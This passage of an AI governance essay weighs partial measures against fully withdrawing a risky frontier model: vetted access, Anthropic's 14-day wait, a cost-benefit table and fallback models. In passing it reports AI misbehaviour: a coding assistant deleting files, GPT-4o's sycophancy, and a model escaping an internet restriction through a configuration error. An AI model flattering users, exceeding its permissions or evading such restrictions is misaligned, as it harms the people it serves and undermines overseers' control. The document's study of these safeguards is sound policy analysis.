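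OpenAI similarly split access to GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This let OpenAI sell Astra for ordinary work even though it had classed the model's cyber capability as Critical.

Vetting works well against misuse by strangers, but criminals can still steal approved users' accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a company considers keeping a dangerous model available to approved customers, then cuts them off too for this reason. Vetting also works poorly against a model that misbehaves by itself, because approved users get the version with fewer restrictions.

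### Anthropic's 14-day rule

A trial rule at Anthropic bars the company for 14 days from using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Safety work is exempt, but only once Anthropic has judged the model safe to run internally, Mynavi News reports. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successor, and customers lose nothing.

Two estimates suggest that the wait would have a modest effect. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) predicts that 14-day waits throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from models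 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that such figures are very uncertain.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Having such a close substitute also means a developer loses less by waiting, but it reduces the slowdown by about as much. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run may do even less to slow dangerous capabilities. In Lifland's model, its effect is two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

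Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Even if self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests starting the clock only when a company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model certainly shouldn't use it to build a successor. Patel's proposal would stop a company from withholding a model from customers while using it to pull further ahead, but it would also give the company a reason to release the model early.

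### Comparing the risk removed with the value lost

A firm can choose between these measures by comparing the share of the risk that each one removes with the share of the product's value that it gives up. Suppose the coding assistant is worth $10 million a week to its developer, including the customers it keeps from leaving. Removing its tools cuts the risk by 80% and the value by 30%. The table adds the value lost to the expected harm that remains, counting only harm that the developer would pay for:

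| Expected weekly harm with tools on | Cost of keeping everything on | Cost of removing tools | Cost of a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | $3.4 million | $10 million |
| $8 million | $8 million | $4.6 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $13 million | $10 million |

Removing the tools is the cheapest choice when the expected harm is between $3.75 million and $35 million. At $8 million, the firm would refuse a full stop but should still remove the tools. Above $35 million, it should stop completely, because the fifth of the risk that remains without the tools would cost more than the 70% of the value that the firm would keep.

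The same shares can change the outcome of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a firm that stops loses 10 to its rival and removes only 5 of expected harm to itself. If a firm that removes tools loses 3 to its rival and avoids 4 of expected harm to itself, each firm gains by removing them, whatever its rival does. If both do it, their competitive losses cancel out and each ends up at −2 instead of −10, without needing an agreement or inspectors.

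This depends heavily on the assumption that the restriction removes 80% of the risk. A firm can estimate lost value from its sales, but it usually has to guess how much risk it has removed. Anthropic's figure of 95% of sessions without a handover helps estimate the value lost to its classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they prevent. The share of risk removed may also fall as attackers find ways around a restriction.

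### When a partial measure fails

Going back to an older model doesn't help if the older model has the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues list withdrawing several earlier versions as an option. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so passing those requests to it would have removed little of that danger. A developer should test the old model for the new fault before relying on it, even if the old model has run for months without complaints.

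Removing a function does not stop dangerous behaviour that doesn't depend on it. The coding assistant could lose permission to delete files and still write a program that deletes them when an engineer runs it. Turning off web browsing would not have made GPT-4o less sycophantic, because the harm was in the conversation. A restriction on internet access also fails if a configuration error lets the model get around it, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026.

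A partial measure can also replace a full stop that is needed. If the coding assistant causes $50 million of expected harm a week but its developer would pay for only $20 million of it, the developer will remove the tools and keep selling, although stopping would be better overall. The developer can also cite the restriction as proof that it has acted, which makes further action less likely. One protection is to decide beforehand what evidence would lead to a full stop, such as another deleted file after the tools are off, and to set a date for reviewing the restriction.

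### Preparing a substitute

A company can make withdrawing a model less costly by having customers test an older one before anything goes wrong. Suppose the older model keeps 70% of the coding assistant's value once customers have switched to it. If switching takes five days, during which customers get nothing, a week without the best model costs the firm about $8 million. If customers have already tested the older model and can switch within an hour, the week costs about $3 million. The firm would then withdraw its best model over a much smaller danger, provided the older model doesn't share the fault.

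Anthropic has promised to keep the parameters of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring an old model back. But a stored model can't serve customers until the company has chips and software ready to run it. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore GPT-4o, even though it had been using the model only days before. Sending a small share of ordinary traffic every week to an older model kept as a fallback would show whether it is ready to run and whether its quality is still acceptable.

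O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to put these measures into contracts, so that customers know a restriction may come and have fallbacks for safety-critical work. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked Fable 5 request goes to an Opus model by default, but businesses that connect their own software to Fable 5 have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops without going to another model.
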